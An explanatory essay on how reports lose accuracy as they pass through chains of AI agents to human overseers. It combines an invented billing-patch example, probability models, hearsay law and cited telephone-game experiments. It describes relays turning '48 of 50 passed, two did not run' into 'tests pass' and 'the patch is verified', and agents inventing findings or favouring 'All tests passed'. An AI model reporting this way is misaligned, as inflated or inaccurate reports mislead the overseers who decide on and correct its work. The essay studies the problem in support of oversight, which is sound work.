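# How Reliable Are Reports That AI Systems Pass Along to Human Overseers?

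## From the system that did the work to the person who reads about it

Several AI systems often share one piece of work, and the person responsible for it learns what happened from one system's report on the others. For example, one system edits a computer program, another tests the edit, and a third writes up the outcome for an engineer. The engineer therefore learns about the work secondhand or thirdhand. How useful the report is depends on what the first system observed, how each later system handled the account, and how the engineer reads it.

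### Models, agents and orchestrators

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and by itself it can only write. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the UK AI Security Institute helped to build for reading long records of AI work. It uses "AI model" for the fixed numerical weights of the network, and "AI agent" for a model that can act with tools, for instance by running a command or editing a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, usually without a person looking at each turn.

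An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among subagents, each of which carries out one part and reports back. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the search and starts three to five subagents at a time. Each subagent searches separately and condenses what it finds. The lead agent then combines the findings, and another agent adds citations. A fact from a web page can therefore pass through three agents before it reaches the user.

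These agents see little of each other's work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write machine-checkable mathematical proofs. Each subagent runs in isolation, without access to the orchestrator's conversation, and acts only on the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator gives it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a supervising agent does not see what a subagent has read unless the subagent passes it on, and usually cannot see the subagent's reasoning either. The supervisor could ask for more, but checking intermediate work takes time and space. So the orchestrator depends on the subagents' reports, and the person who reads the final report depends on the orchestrator's account of them.

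Further work also builds on summaries. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a design for dividing large tasks into a hierarchy of smaller ones. An orchestrator merges its workers' reports into a result with a summary, a resolved or unresolved outcome and references to the evidence. Orchestrators whose subtasks depend on earlier ones start from summaries of those results. A detail left out of an early summary may be missing from all the work that depends on it.

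### Why people read the summary

The full record usually exists, but it can be too long for a person to read. Pilditch and colleagues examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper from a brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it. The orchestrator launched subagents 79 times, and their work accounted for 89% of the tokens, so someone who read everything the orchestrator wrote would still have missed most of what happened. The tool's built-in labels for subagents don't fully solve this problem, because they come from the instructions each subagent received. Pilditch and colleagues note that these may differ from what the subagent did.

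Speed makes this worse. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, and that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. The systems produce a longer record in less time, but people read no faster than before. Tasks are also getting longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the company's newer models as practical to leave running for hours on large coding tasks.

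People who have access to an agent's log may still be unable to find what they need in it. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, collected 3,973 logs of coding agents, which averaged 35,664 lines each. They gave five people ten minutes to complete five search tasks in a set of 25 such logs, such as finding a run in which the agent repeated one command at least 20 times. With a standard text viewer, the participants got 2 of 25 answers right. With a viewer that drew each run as a graph, they got 21 right. The study is tiny, everyone used the text viewer first, and the tasks suited visual search, so the size of the gap means little. The low score with the text viewer is still a bad sign for any plan that relies on a busy person opening the raw log.

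Another model can read the log and summarise it, which leaves the person less to read. But this adds one more system between the event and the reader, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that a model used as a judge can overstate its confidence and make errors that are hard to verify.

### An invented example: fifty tests

Suppose a company wants to fix a fault in its billing software. An AI agent writes a patch, which is a small change to the program, and an orchestrator sends a subagent to run the software's 50 automatic tests. Of these, 48 pass and two never run, and the subagent reports this accurately. The orchestrator writes "tests pass" in its own report. A separate summariser, which condenses the day's work for management, writes "the patch is verified". A manager reads this line and approves the patch.

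The subagent, with its log of the test run, is the original source because it first observed the thing reported. The orchestrator and the summariser are relays, since each receives a claim and passes it on in its own output. The report makes one hop from subagent to orchestrator and another from orchestrator to summariser. The sequence from the original source to the manager is a chain. The manager is the overseer, the person who must act on the final report. The line the manager reads lacks provenance, meaning a record of where the claim came from and which relays it passed through.

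Nobody lied here, and no single step looks outrageous. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise reports from practice that critical details are "often lost or summarized away" after several handoffs through an orchestrator. Anthropic gives no figures for this, but Ghafouri and Ferrara measured such losses in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) by passing texts down long chains of models.

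### Four ways the manager can end up misled

**The source was wrong.** Suppose instead that the subagent had misread its log, and one of the 48 tests had failed. Both relays could copy "48 passed, two did not run" exactly, and the manager would still believe something false. Better relays can't correct this error, so someone has to read the log or run the tests again.

**A relay changed the content.** The summariser turned a claim about tests into a claim about the patch. These claims differ because a test covers only the behaviour its writer thought of, so a patch could pass all 50 tests and still send a customer the wrong invoice. "Verified" is also vague. According to Anthropic, a checking agent told only to decide whether some output is good, with no further criteria, will "rubber-stamp" it, so "verified" can mean very little even when a check took place.

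**A relay dropped the support status.** Support status is how well a claim is backed: whether someone observed, inferred or guessed it, and whether anyone checked it. The subagent's report separated 48 observed results from two unchecked ones, but the orchestrator's "tests pass" covers both groups. Since no test failed, one could defend that sentence, which makes the loss hard to catch. The same loss may have occurred in a real case, the research paper from the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied. It cited 46 works, and an ordinary reference list would not show which of them had been confirmed. Pilditch and colleagues could confirm 20 in at least one bibliographic registry, found matching titles for 8 more, and could not confirm the remaining 18, though a missing registry entry does not prove that a work is fictitious.

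A single sentence can both change a claim's content and drop its status. "The patch is verified" does both, because it makes a larger claim and implies a check that never happened. A reader can tell the two errors apart by comparing the original and relayed claims without their qualifiers. If a subagent writes "the two remaining tests would probably pass, but I have not run them" and the relay writes "the two remaining tests would pass", the claim is the same, but the relay has left out that the subagent was unsure and had not run the tests.

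**The reader misjudged the report.** This failure is easiest to see when the report is good. If the manager had received "48 of 50 passed, two did not run" and approved the patch out of habit, the fault would lie with the manager alone. Habitual approval is a realistic worry. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the prompts that ask their permission for an action. The company cites the figure to support a mode with fewer prompts, and it concedes that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, so we can't tell from the figure alone how many approvals were careless. But when approval is this common, an approval by itself is weak evidence that anyone thought about the request. A reader can also err by dismissing a sound report because a machine wrote it.

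### Fidelity and truth

Fidelity is how closely the final report matches what the original source reported, whether or not the source was right. Truth is a matter of how things stand in the world. A perfect copy of a false claim is faithful and false, and a garbled report can be true by luck. The billing patch allows all four combinations:

| | The final claim is true | The final claim is false |
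|---|---|---|
| **The report matches the source** | The subagent counted correctly, and the manager reads "48 of 50 passed, two did not run". | The subagent miscounted, and the manager reads its wrong count word for word. |
| **The report departs from the source** | The manager reads "the patch works". No test run established this, but the patch does work. | The manager reads "all 50 tests passed". Two of them never ran. |

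The lower left cell is the deceptively dangerous one. If the patch works, the company learns nothing from the episode, and the manager probably trusts the summariser more. A record of good outcomes can therefore build confidence in a chain that loses information at every step and has so far worked by luck.

Separating fidelity from truth also makes checking easier. A reviewer can check fidelity by comparing the final report with the subagent's log, without knowing whether the software works, but has to examine the software to check truth. A faithful report gives the reader only what the subagent recorded, and how far to trust that record is a separate question.

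A faithful report can also be short. "48 of 50 passed, two did not run" fits on one line and would have been useful to the manager. The relays in the example shortened the report by removing the information the decision depended on.

### Chains and panels

A chain passes along one observation, while in a panel several systems each examine the same thing and report side by side. If three subagents each ran the 50 tests on separate machines, their reports would form a panel, and their agreement would be some evidence that the tests pass. If three summarisers each read the orchestrator's "tests pass" and wrote "the patch is verified", their reports would look like a panel to the manager but would still be a chain, because all three rest on one test run.

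An orchestrator with many subagents is sometimes better described as several chains that meet at a common relay than as a panel. In Anthropic's research product, for example, the subagents explore different aspects of a question, so each finding may rest on one subagent alone.

Each hop in a chain is another chance to lose information, and the resulting drop in reliability can be calculated under stated assumptions. In a panel, the danger is that the members share a mistake. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of 580 orchestrator outputs five times by the kind of research activity it contained. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs, about 82%. The researchers treat this as a measure of the model's consistency with itself and say it does not make the labels correct. Checking that would require a comparison with something outside the model, such as labels from human experts.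 The agent whose work was being labelled also ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Hearsay and retold stories

Courts have dealt with second-hand reports for centuries. *Article VIII. Hearsay* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013), which apply in United States federal courts, defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2023) excludes such statements unless an exception applies. According to the official notes, a witness may fail in perception, memory or narration, and cross-examination is the main way to expose the failure. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay* presents these possible failures as questions, including whether the witness in fact perceived the event and whether he used words in their ordinary sense. Asking those two questions about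 the billing patch would have revealed that nobody saw the outcome of two tests and that "verified" had an unusual meaning.

The law also makes a similar distinction between fidelity and truth. Suppose a car manufacturer cancels a dealer's franchise and produces customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters are not hearsay for that purpose, because it matters only that customers wrote them. Likewise, the orchestrator's message is good evidence that it reported success, but much weaker evidence that the tests passed. When one statement contains another, Rule 805 requires each to satisfy an exception to the hearsay rule. The notes give the example of a hospital record that states a patient's age as reported by his wife. Both the record and the wife's statement need some assurance of reliability.

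Hearsay worries courts less when the original speaker is present and open to questions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) supported an amendment to Rule 801 on the grounds that the dangers of hearsay are "largely nonexistent" in that situation. The Supreme Court (2026) has ordered the amendment into effect from December 1, 2026. A subagent is often unavailable for questioning. In the arrangement that Anthropic describes, it terminates once it has returned its result, so an overseer who doubts the result can only check the log.

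The legal comparison is only an analogy. The rules define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so an AI system's output does not fit the definition as written. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has been considering a separate Rule 707 for evidence from machine-learning systems. In May 2026 it had not yet decided whether to revise the draft, seek further comment or study it longer.

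The other precedent comes from psychology. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite his work among the studies that found retelling simplifies and homogenises a story. AI relays closely parallel these experiments, except that a relay usually has the whole incoming report in front of it as it writes, which matters for any remedy. When the orchestrator left out the two tests that never ran, it still had the subagent's count and could have copied it.

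## How reliability falls along a chain

The subagent that ran the billing tests could have misread its log, and each relay after it could have altered the result. To work out how much to trust the manager's one-line report, we need a measure of how strong a report is and a rule for how that strength changes at each relay.

### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. If a subagent writes "pass" for 90% of working patches and 10% of broken ones, its "pass" has a likelihood ratio of 9. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, a 1982 study of legal reasoning by Schum and Martin, treats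 this ratio as a natural measure of what courts call relevance.

The odds after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a patch is as likely to work as not, the odds that it works are 1 to 1, and the subagent's "pass" raises them to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If only one patch in ten works, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same report raises them to 1 to 1, a 50% chance.

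Accuracy is a poor substitute for this ratio. Suppose 95% of patches work and a relay writes "pass" whatever it receives. It is right 95% of the time, more often than the subagent, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its reports give no evidence about whether a patch works.

### The simplest chain

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The original source is right with probability s. The report then passes through n relays, each of which flips it with probability e, turning "pass" into "fail" or "fail" into "pass". After one relay, the report is right if the source was right and the relay copied it, or if the source was wrong and the relay flipped it. The total probability is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

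The calculation gets easier if we track the margin over a coin toss, 2s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a useless one. Putting the one-hop probability in place of s gives a new margin of (2s − 1)(1 − 2e). Each further hop multiplies the margin by 1 − 2e again, so after n hops:

P(final report is right) = ½ + ½(2s − 1)(1 − 2e)ⁿ

For a source that is right 90% of the time and relays that each flip 5% of reports, the formula gives:

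| Hops | Probability that the report is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 1.2 |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.79 cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half, so it is more serious than it looks. The 5% is only an illustration, and real relays lose more or less depending on the text and their instructions.

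With these numbers, better relays help more than a better source. A perfect source behind the same three relays would give a ratio of only 6.4, so the manager would do better to read the 90% source directly. Keeping the 90% source and cutting each relay's error rate to 1% would give 7.1.

In this model the factors multiply, so a bad relay does the same damage wherever it sits in the chain. Schum and Martin similarly conclude that a chain of legal inference cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is, provided each step depends only on the one next to it.

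### Craig, Hooper and Laplace

The problem is much older than AI. In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how long the testimony for the life of Christ would remain credible. In the French edition of his book, *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (Craig, 2011), he supposes that a historian gives the first witness some amount of probability and that each successive witness removes a tenth of that original amount, so nothing perceptible is left by the eleventh. He also has delay reduce the probability, in proportion to the square of the time elapsed.

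Craig calculated that a purely oral tradition from four Gospel writers would have faded after about 800 years. He assumed that a written account starts with ten times as much probability and loses less at each copying, so he calculated that the written Gospels would last 3,150 years. He inferred that Christ would have to return within 1,454 years, before the evidence faded.

Craig assumed his rates of loss without measuring them. He also subtracted a fixed amount of probability for each witness, so it eventually reaches zero, whereas the formula above only approaches even odds. MacTutor's online biography *John Craig* quotes a kinder reading by Stephen Stigler, in which Craig's "probability" is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Zero would then mean that a report gives no evidence either way, not that it is false, and subtracting a fixed amount would divide the ratio by a fixed factor.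 This doesn't fit the simple chain either, because there the ratio falls by about a third at the first hop and a fifth at the third.

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous paper that scholars now attribute to the bishop George Hooper, gave a better rule the same year, which was to multiply the reporters' credibilities. If each reporter gives five sixths of certainty, a second-hand report gives five sixths of five sixths, and so on. Hooper compared the decline to the present value of money due in the future. If each reporter gives 100/106 of certainty, half the certainty is gone after 12 transmissions. At 100/101, it takes about 70. Hooper used this difference to argue that written tradition could outlast oral tradition by thousands of years, because it has fewer errors and its copies last longer.

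Hooper counted only the cases in which nobody erred. For the chain in the table, that gives 0.77 after three hops instead of 0.79, because it leaves out the cases in which errors cancel. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace included those cases in 1814, in a chapter that Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Laplace asks how credible a report of a number drawn from an urn remains after it passes through a line of witnesses. When the urn holds only two numbers, his rule becomes the formula above. He also called Craig's analysis "faulty".

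### The ceiling set by invention

So far a relay has been equally likely to err in either direction. In practice, leaving out a finding and making one up are different errors, and they can have very different rates. Let a be the probability that a relay reports a finding the source made, and b the probability that it reports a finding the source did not make. Let h and f be the probabilities that the source itself reports the finding when it is true and when it is false. The likelihood ratio of the relayed report is then:

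(h(a − b) + b) / (f(a − b) + b)

A perfect source has h = 1 and f = 0, which reduces the ratio to a/b. If the relay passes on 98% of true findings and invents a finding in 2% of cases where there is none, this is 0.98/0.02, or 49. No source can give the overseer a higher ratio through that relay. A source with a ratio of 99 (right 99% of the time either way) reaches the overseer with a ratio of about 33, and one with a ratio of 999 with about 47. With three such relays in a row, the maximum drops to about 16, because a finding invented at any of them can reach the overseer.

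The formula has the same structure as Schum and Martin's for a witness who reports an event that bears on guilt. They point out that the ratio of h to f is not enough on its own, since 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4. After the relay just described, the first ratio falls to 3.5 and the second to 2.0. The same rate of invention lowers the ratio more when the source rarely reports anything, because invented reports then make up a larger share of what the relay passes on.

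Small changes in b therefore have large effects. If the relay stopped omitting findings, its ceiling would rise only from 49 to 50, whereas halving its invention rate to 1% would raise the ceiling to 98. Omitting 10% of findings would lower the ceiling to 45, but inventing 10% would lower it to 9.8. Inventions make the relay's other reports less credible because the overseer cannot tell them from real findings, while omissions leave the credibility of the reports that do arrive almost unchanged.

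Relayed reports are less reliable when true findings are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 files contain a serious fault and a perfect source identifies all ten. The relay reports nearly all of them but also invents a fault in 2% of the other 990 files, which is about 20. About two thirds of the reported faults are therefore false, even though the source made no mistakes. Laplace gave a more extreme example with a single witness. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says that the ball drawn from it is white. The chance that he is right is 9/1008, less than 1%.

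Omissions still matter because they affect how much an overseer can conclude from a report that mentions no fault. If the 98% relay reports no fault, its report favours a sound file by 49 to 1. If the relay omitted 20% of faults, the same report would favour a sound file by only about 5 to 1. A manager who releases software whenever the report mentions no fault should worry about omissions first.

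One act can also be both errors at once: by omitting the two tests that never ran, the billing orchestrator invented a clean result.

### Rewriting cannot add information

The steady decline along the simple chain is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact in question, Y the source's report and Z the relay's version. If the relay's only access to X is through Y, we write X → Y → Z, and the theorem states that:

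I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. In the worked example, the source's report carries 0.53 bits about the patch, and the report after three hops carries 0.26. The third relay could not bring that back to 0.53 by rewording the report. Writing "verified" instead of "passed", for example, makes the report sound stronger without adding evidence.

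The two sides are equal if the relay keeps everything in the source's report that bears on X, which a one-line count of the tests can do. The theorem limits only what a message contains. A manager may understand a clear summary better than the full log and so learn more from it.

This argument assumes that the relay has no other access to the facts. If the orchestrator runs the two missing tests itself, its report can carry more information than the subagent's. The orchestrator is then a second source, and it should report its result alongside the subagent's. How much weight that result deserves depends on whether the two agents' errors are related. If the orchestrator merges everything into "tests pass", the manager cannot tell whether the tests were run once or twice.

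People may be bad at telling these cases apart. Schum and Martin had 20 people assess the evidence in a case. When they judged each item of testimony as a whole, they gave about as much weight to a second witness who repeated the first as they gave to the first. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities behind each step, the weights calculated from their answers were much lower for the second witness. Even those lower weights are too high for a relay that only copies, since a copy adds nothing to an original the reader has already seen.

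A language model's general knowledge from training is harder to classify. If a subagent misspells the name of a common programming function, a relay that corrects it adds information from outside the chain. But the same tendency could lead the relay to "correct" a surprising result that was true. If most patches work, changing an occasional "fail" to "pass" might even raise the relay's average accuracy, while removing the failure reports that the overseer most needs.

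### Where the simple model breaks down

If the error rate e differs between relays, each relay simply contributes its own factor of 1 − 2e. Error that depends on the report's content is harder to account for. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that an improbable claim can lower a witness's credibility, but not if the claim is improbable only because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery. So a relay's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on one surprising report.

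Errors may also run mostly in one direction. Suppose each relay turns 10% of "fail" reports into "pass" and never does the reverse. After three hops from the same 90% source, "pass" has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, but "fail" still favours a broken patch by 9 to 1 because no relay could have produced a "fail" by mistake. Schum and Martin found a similar effect in testimony. A witness who testifies against his own preference deserves more weight, and their formulas show why. An overseer who knows the direction of a chain's errors can therefore trust some of its reports far more than others.

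**Independent hops.** The formula assumes that relays err independently. Suppose that every relay copies 90% of claims perfectly and is at chance on the same difficult 10%. Each relay still errs 5% of the time on average, but the final report is right 86% of the time after either three hops or thirty, because the easy claims are always copied correctly and the hard ones fall to chance at the first hop. This is better than the formula's 79% for three hops, but the average doesn't show that the report is worthless for the hard claims.

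A relay's error rates can also depend on whether the fact it reports is true. Schum and Martin warn that a chain may then fail to support its conclusion even though every step seems to. Suppose a source writes "pass" for 60% of working patches and 40% of broken ones. For working patches, the relay writes "pass" after 70% of the source's passes and 20% of its fails. For broken patches, perhaps because their reports are longer and messier, those rates are 90% and 30%. The source passes working patches more often than broken ones, and the relay writes "pass" more often after a pass than after a fail. Yet the final report says "pass" for 50% of working patches and 54% of broken ones, so reading "pass" should make the manager slightly less confident that the patch works.

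**Yes/no claims.** Many reports name one possibility out of several. For N equally likely possibilities, Laplace's rule gives:

P(final report is right) = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × the product of (v − (1 − v)/(N − 1)) over all speakers

Here v is the probability that a speaker correctly states what he saw or received. If the claim is which of ten files contains the fault, the final report from the 90% source and three 95% relays is right 77% of the time. That is close to the yes/no figure, but the prior probability is 10% instead of 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 31 instead of 3.8. A specific detail is stronger evidence because an error along the chain would probably have led to a different file being named.

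This advantage disappears if errors favour a particular answer. In another of Laplace's examples, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If he has no reason to prefer 79, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. If he has a stake in 79 and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability falls to 7.5%. A coding agent's errors could well favour "All tests passed" in the same way, because that is the result the agent is working towards and the reader is hoping for.

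Hooper considered a story with six equally notable details, where the reader is 5/6 certain of the whole. If a failure is equally likely to fall on any one detail, the reader can be 35/36 certain of each. So an overseer may reasonably trust one figure in a long report while doubting that the whole report is correct.

### Can a chain create knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony only passes knowledge along or can also produce it. On the transmission view, testimony spreads what a speaker already knew but can't produce new knowledge, just as memory only preserves what a person already knew. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of this view, distinguishes two versions of it in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999). The stronger version requires every speaker in the chain to know the claim, while the weaker requires only the first speaker to know it.

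Her most discussed case against the view, which Carter and Nickel examine in *On Testimony and Transmission*, concerns a creationist teacher who teaches evolutionary theory without believing it, and whose students come to know it. If knowing something requires believing it, as is usually assumed, the students learn the theory from someone who does not know it, which counts against the stronger version. Carter and Nickel report that critics reply that the case does not refute the weaker version, because whoever taught the teacher presumably did know the theory.

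Lackey also offers counterexamples to the weaker version. Her opponents can retreat to requiring only that the first speaker had access to evidence that did not come from testimony. But a hearer might also combine a speaker's uncertain report with her own evidence and learn something that nobody in the chain knew.

The data processing inequality applies to the teacher too. Her students learn only what her materials contained, and in the simple model she is a relay with an error rate of zero. The inequality concerns only the information in her words, while the transmission view also includes a condition on her state of mind. For AI relays, Lackey's case against the stronger version seems right to me. If a relay copies the count of passed tests, an overseer can learn from it that 48 passed without first settling whether a language model believes anything.

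The weaker version is also less secure. Suppose a subagent copies an error message into its report and dismisses it as harmless. The manager recognises the message and realises that the patch will charge customers twice, which neither the subagent nor any relay knew. The manager could work this out only because the relays passed on the message itself along with the subagent's mistaken opinion of it.

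## What survives when AI systems retell a report

Researchers have run experiments like Bartlett's in which language models pass a text along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The results vary widely. In one experiment, two thirds of the details in a news story disappeared within about 20 retellings, while in another, nearly everything survived six retellings.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, credits Perez and colleagues' *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) with describing "attractors", the forms that texts drift towards when models retell them repeatedly. Mohamed and colleagues' *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information degrades along chains of translations. Neither study varied the format of the message, and Zeng notes that most such work did not start from a list of task facts that a program could check. These early experiments showed that repeated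 rewriting distorts text, but they did not measure how much of a work report would reach its reader.

### A news story after 100 relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. They marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, poll results, quotations and hedges (words such as "likely" that soften a claim). They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Another copy of the model, with no memory of earlier steps, received the resulting message and the same instruction. They continued the chain for 100 hops and ran it 100 times.

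On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss came within the first 20 hops, and the count then stayed near nine. The text shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, because the relays mostly deleted details instead of replacing them.

Some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others. The half-life in this table is the number of hops after which half the details of that kind had disappeared.

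| Kind of detail | Examples | Share left after 100 hops | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside, the City Council, $4.7 million, 35 jobs | 50% or more | Over 100 hops |
| Vote counts, dates, people | The 6–3 vote, September 2026, the library director's name | 25–50% | 7–57 hops |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, durations | 62% support, "cost overruns", "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1–3 hops |

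Place names survived in all 100 runs, but the article contained only one, "Riverside". It also contained only one organisation, one sum of money, one vote count and one duration. With a single article, it's hard to tell whether a detail survived because of its type or because of its importance to the story. A report on Riverside's libraries can hardly leave out Riverside, but it can easily leave out that a parks project in 2019 ran 40% over budget.

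The parks project was why a councilman expected the libraries to cost more than planned. Someone deciding whether to support the plan would want to know about it, even if an AI system that has to pick out the important parts might treat it as background.

At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to present the last message to a human reader. The average number of details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8, so the model recovered almost none of the lost details, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

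### A handoff that relays had to copy

Zeng instead tested briefs that handed over a piece of work, such as a software migration. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as the task's owner, the number of days remaining and the new port number. Each relay saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete handoff. A separate grader model then used each message to answer twelve questions, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

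The relays wrote in one of five formats. Two were prose, one without constraints and one with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The other three were JSON (a common machine-readable format) with six fixed headings, a list of subject–predicate–object statements, and a list of labelled values.

With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, the final messages kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format after six hops. Prose with the copying instruction lost nothing. In most formats, the loss occurred at the first hop, when the relay converted the brief into the new format. Unconstrained prose lost a further 0.4 percentage points between the first and sixth hops. When the relay also had to analyse which part of the handoff was most urgent, its messages grew by 24–53%, but the share of facts they kept changed by less than two percentage points.

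The results were much worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. After six hops it had kept 82% of the facts in prose with the copying instruction and only 61% in subject–predicate–object statements. It lost 20% of the facts when it first converted a brief to JSON but only another 4.7 points over the next five hops, while prose with the copying instruction lost 4% at first and another 14.5 points later. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed headings give each fact a stable place, though the model may just have seen a lot of JSON in training.

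DeepSeek-v4-flash was also the grader, so it graded its own messages in the strong-relay runs, which is a weakness of this design. Zeng therefore also searched the messages for the exact wording of each fact, which needs no grader. This search again showed a large gap between the two relays, and the same three formats ranked highest for the small relay.

### Why the two results differ

Chain length explains little of the gap. Quotations and hedges in the library story had half-lives of one to three relays, so many had disappeared well before the sixth, where Zeng's chains ended.

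**The instruction** probably explains a lot. A relay told to share the important parts is supposed to drop the rest, and the next relay has to choose again from what remains, whereas Zeng's relays had to pass on everything. Zeng similarly distinguishes copying from other work, citing a 2026 study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work. Zeng attributes such collapses to each stage having to transform the content, and doesn't consider them inevitable when text passes through many models.

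**The strength of the model** matters too. With the same briefs and instructions, the small relay ended 18 to 37 points below the strong one, depending on the format. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. But Gemini 3.0 Flash is far more capable than the small Qwen model, so weakness alone probably doesn't explain why it lost two thirds of a short article.

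**The content** also differed. Zeng's briefs held only facts that the next worker would need, whereas the library article mixed its main news with background and comment. Percentages in the library story had half-lives of at most three hops, but the strong relay kept nearly every fact in Zeng's software briefs, which included the percentage of traffic that should receive a new version first. So percentages are not inherently fragile, and their survival probably depends on what they are for. Zeng's briefs contained no quotations or hedges, so the 97.3% figure doesn't show whether a strong relay would preserve a word like "probably".

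Neither experiment compared a copying instruction with a selecting one on the same text, so we can't say precisely how much each of these causes contributed to the gap. In the billing patch example, a summariser that has to condense the day's work is like Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays. If its instructions also said to copy all test counts exactly, including the count of tests that did not run, it would be closer to Zeng's.

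### Damage from repeated editing

An instruction to keep everything may not be enough when the relay also has to reorganise the material. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to music notation. Its tasks come in pairs, with the second undoing the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Each step ran in a separate session.

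After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost about a quarter. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into content they kept. Those errors are harder for an overseer to notice than deletions, because nothing looks missing. Tasks that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more harm than local changes. Python code was the only domain in which most models returned the document almost intact.

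Gemini 3 Flash kept only 36%, so a stronger model might also have done somewhat better with the library story. But these figures come from edits to documents of several thousand tokens, so they don't translate into error rates for a short report. The models are also from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, which Laban and colleagues date 16 months apart.

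Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to edit files and run code in a basic set-up, and all four did slightly worse than without them. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools allowed a model to change one line without retyping the rest, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. A better-designed agent might use the tools more effectively.

### Summaries of summaries

Each agent in a chain may lose information because its message is short, or because the account it received was already incomplete. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated these causes using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. The 300 characters were enough in principle,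 because the designers could state each game's rules within that limit, and agents that received the designers' notes nearly always did well.

All six models did worse in a chain than alone. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth life.

Liu then gave each new agent the full record of earlier lives instead of a note. On the ten games where each of three models had lost the most performance, these agents did about as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not hurt performance. In another version, the next player still received only 300 characters, but the agent that wrote them could read the full record. This recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, then, most of the loss came from writing each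 note from the previous note rather than from the full record.

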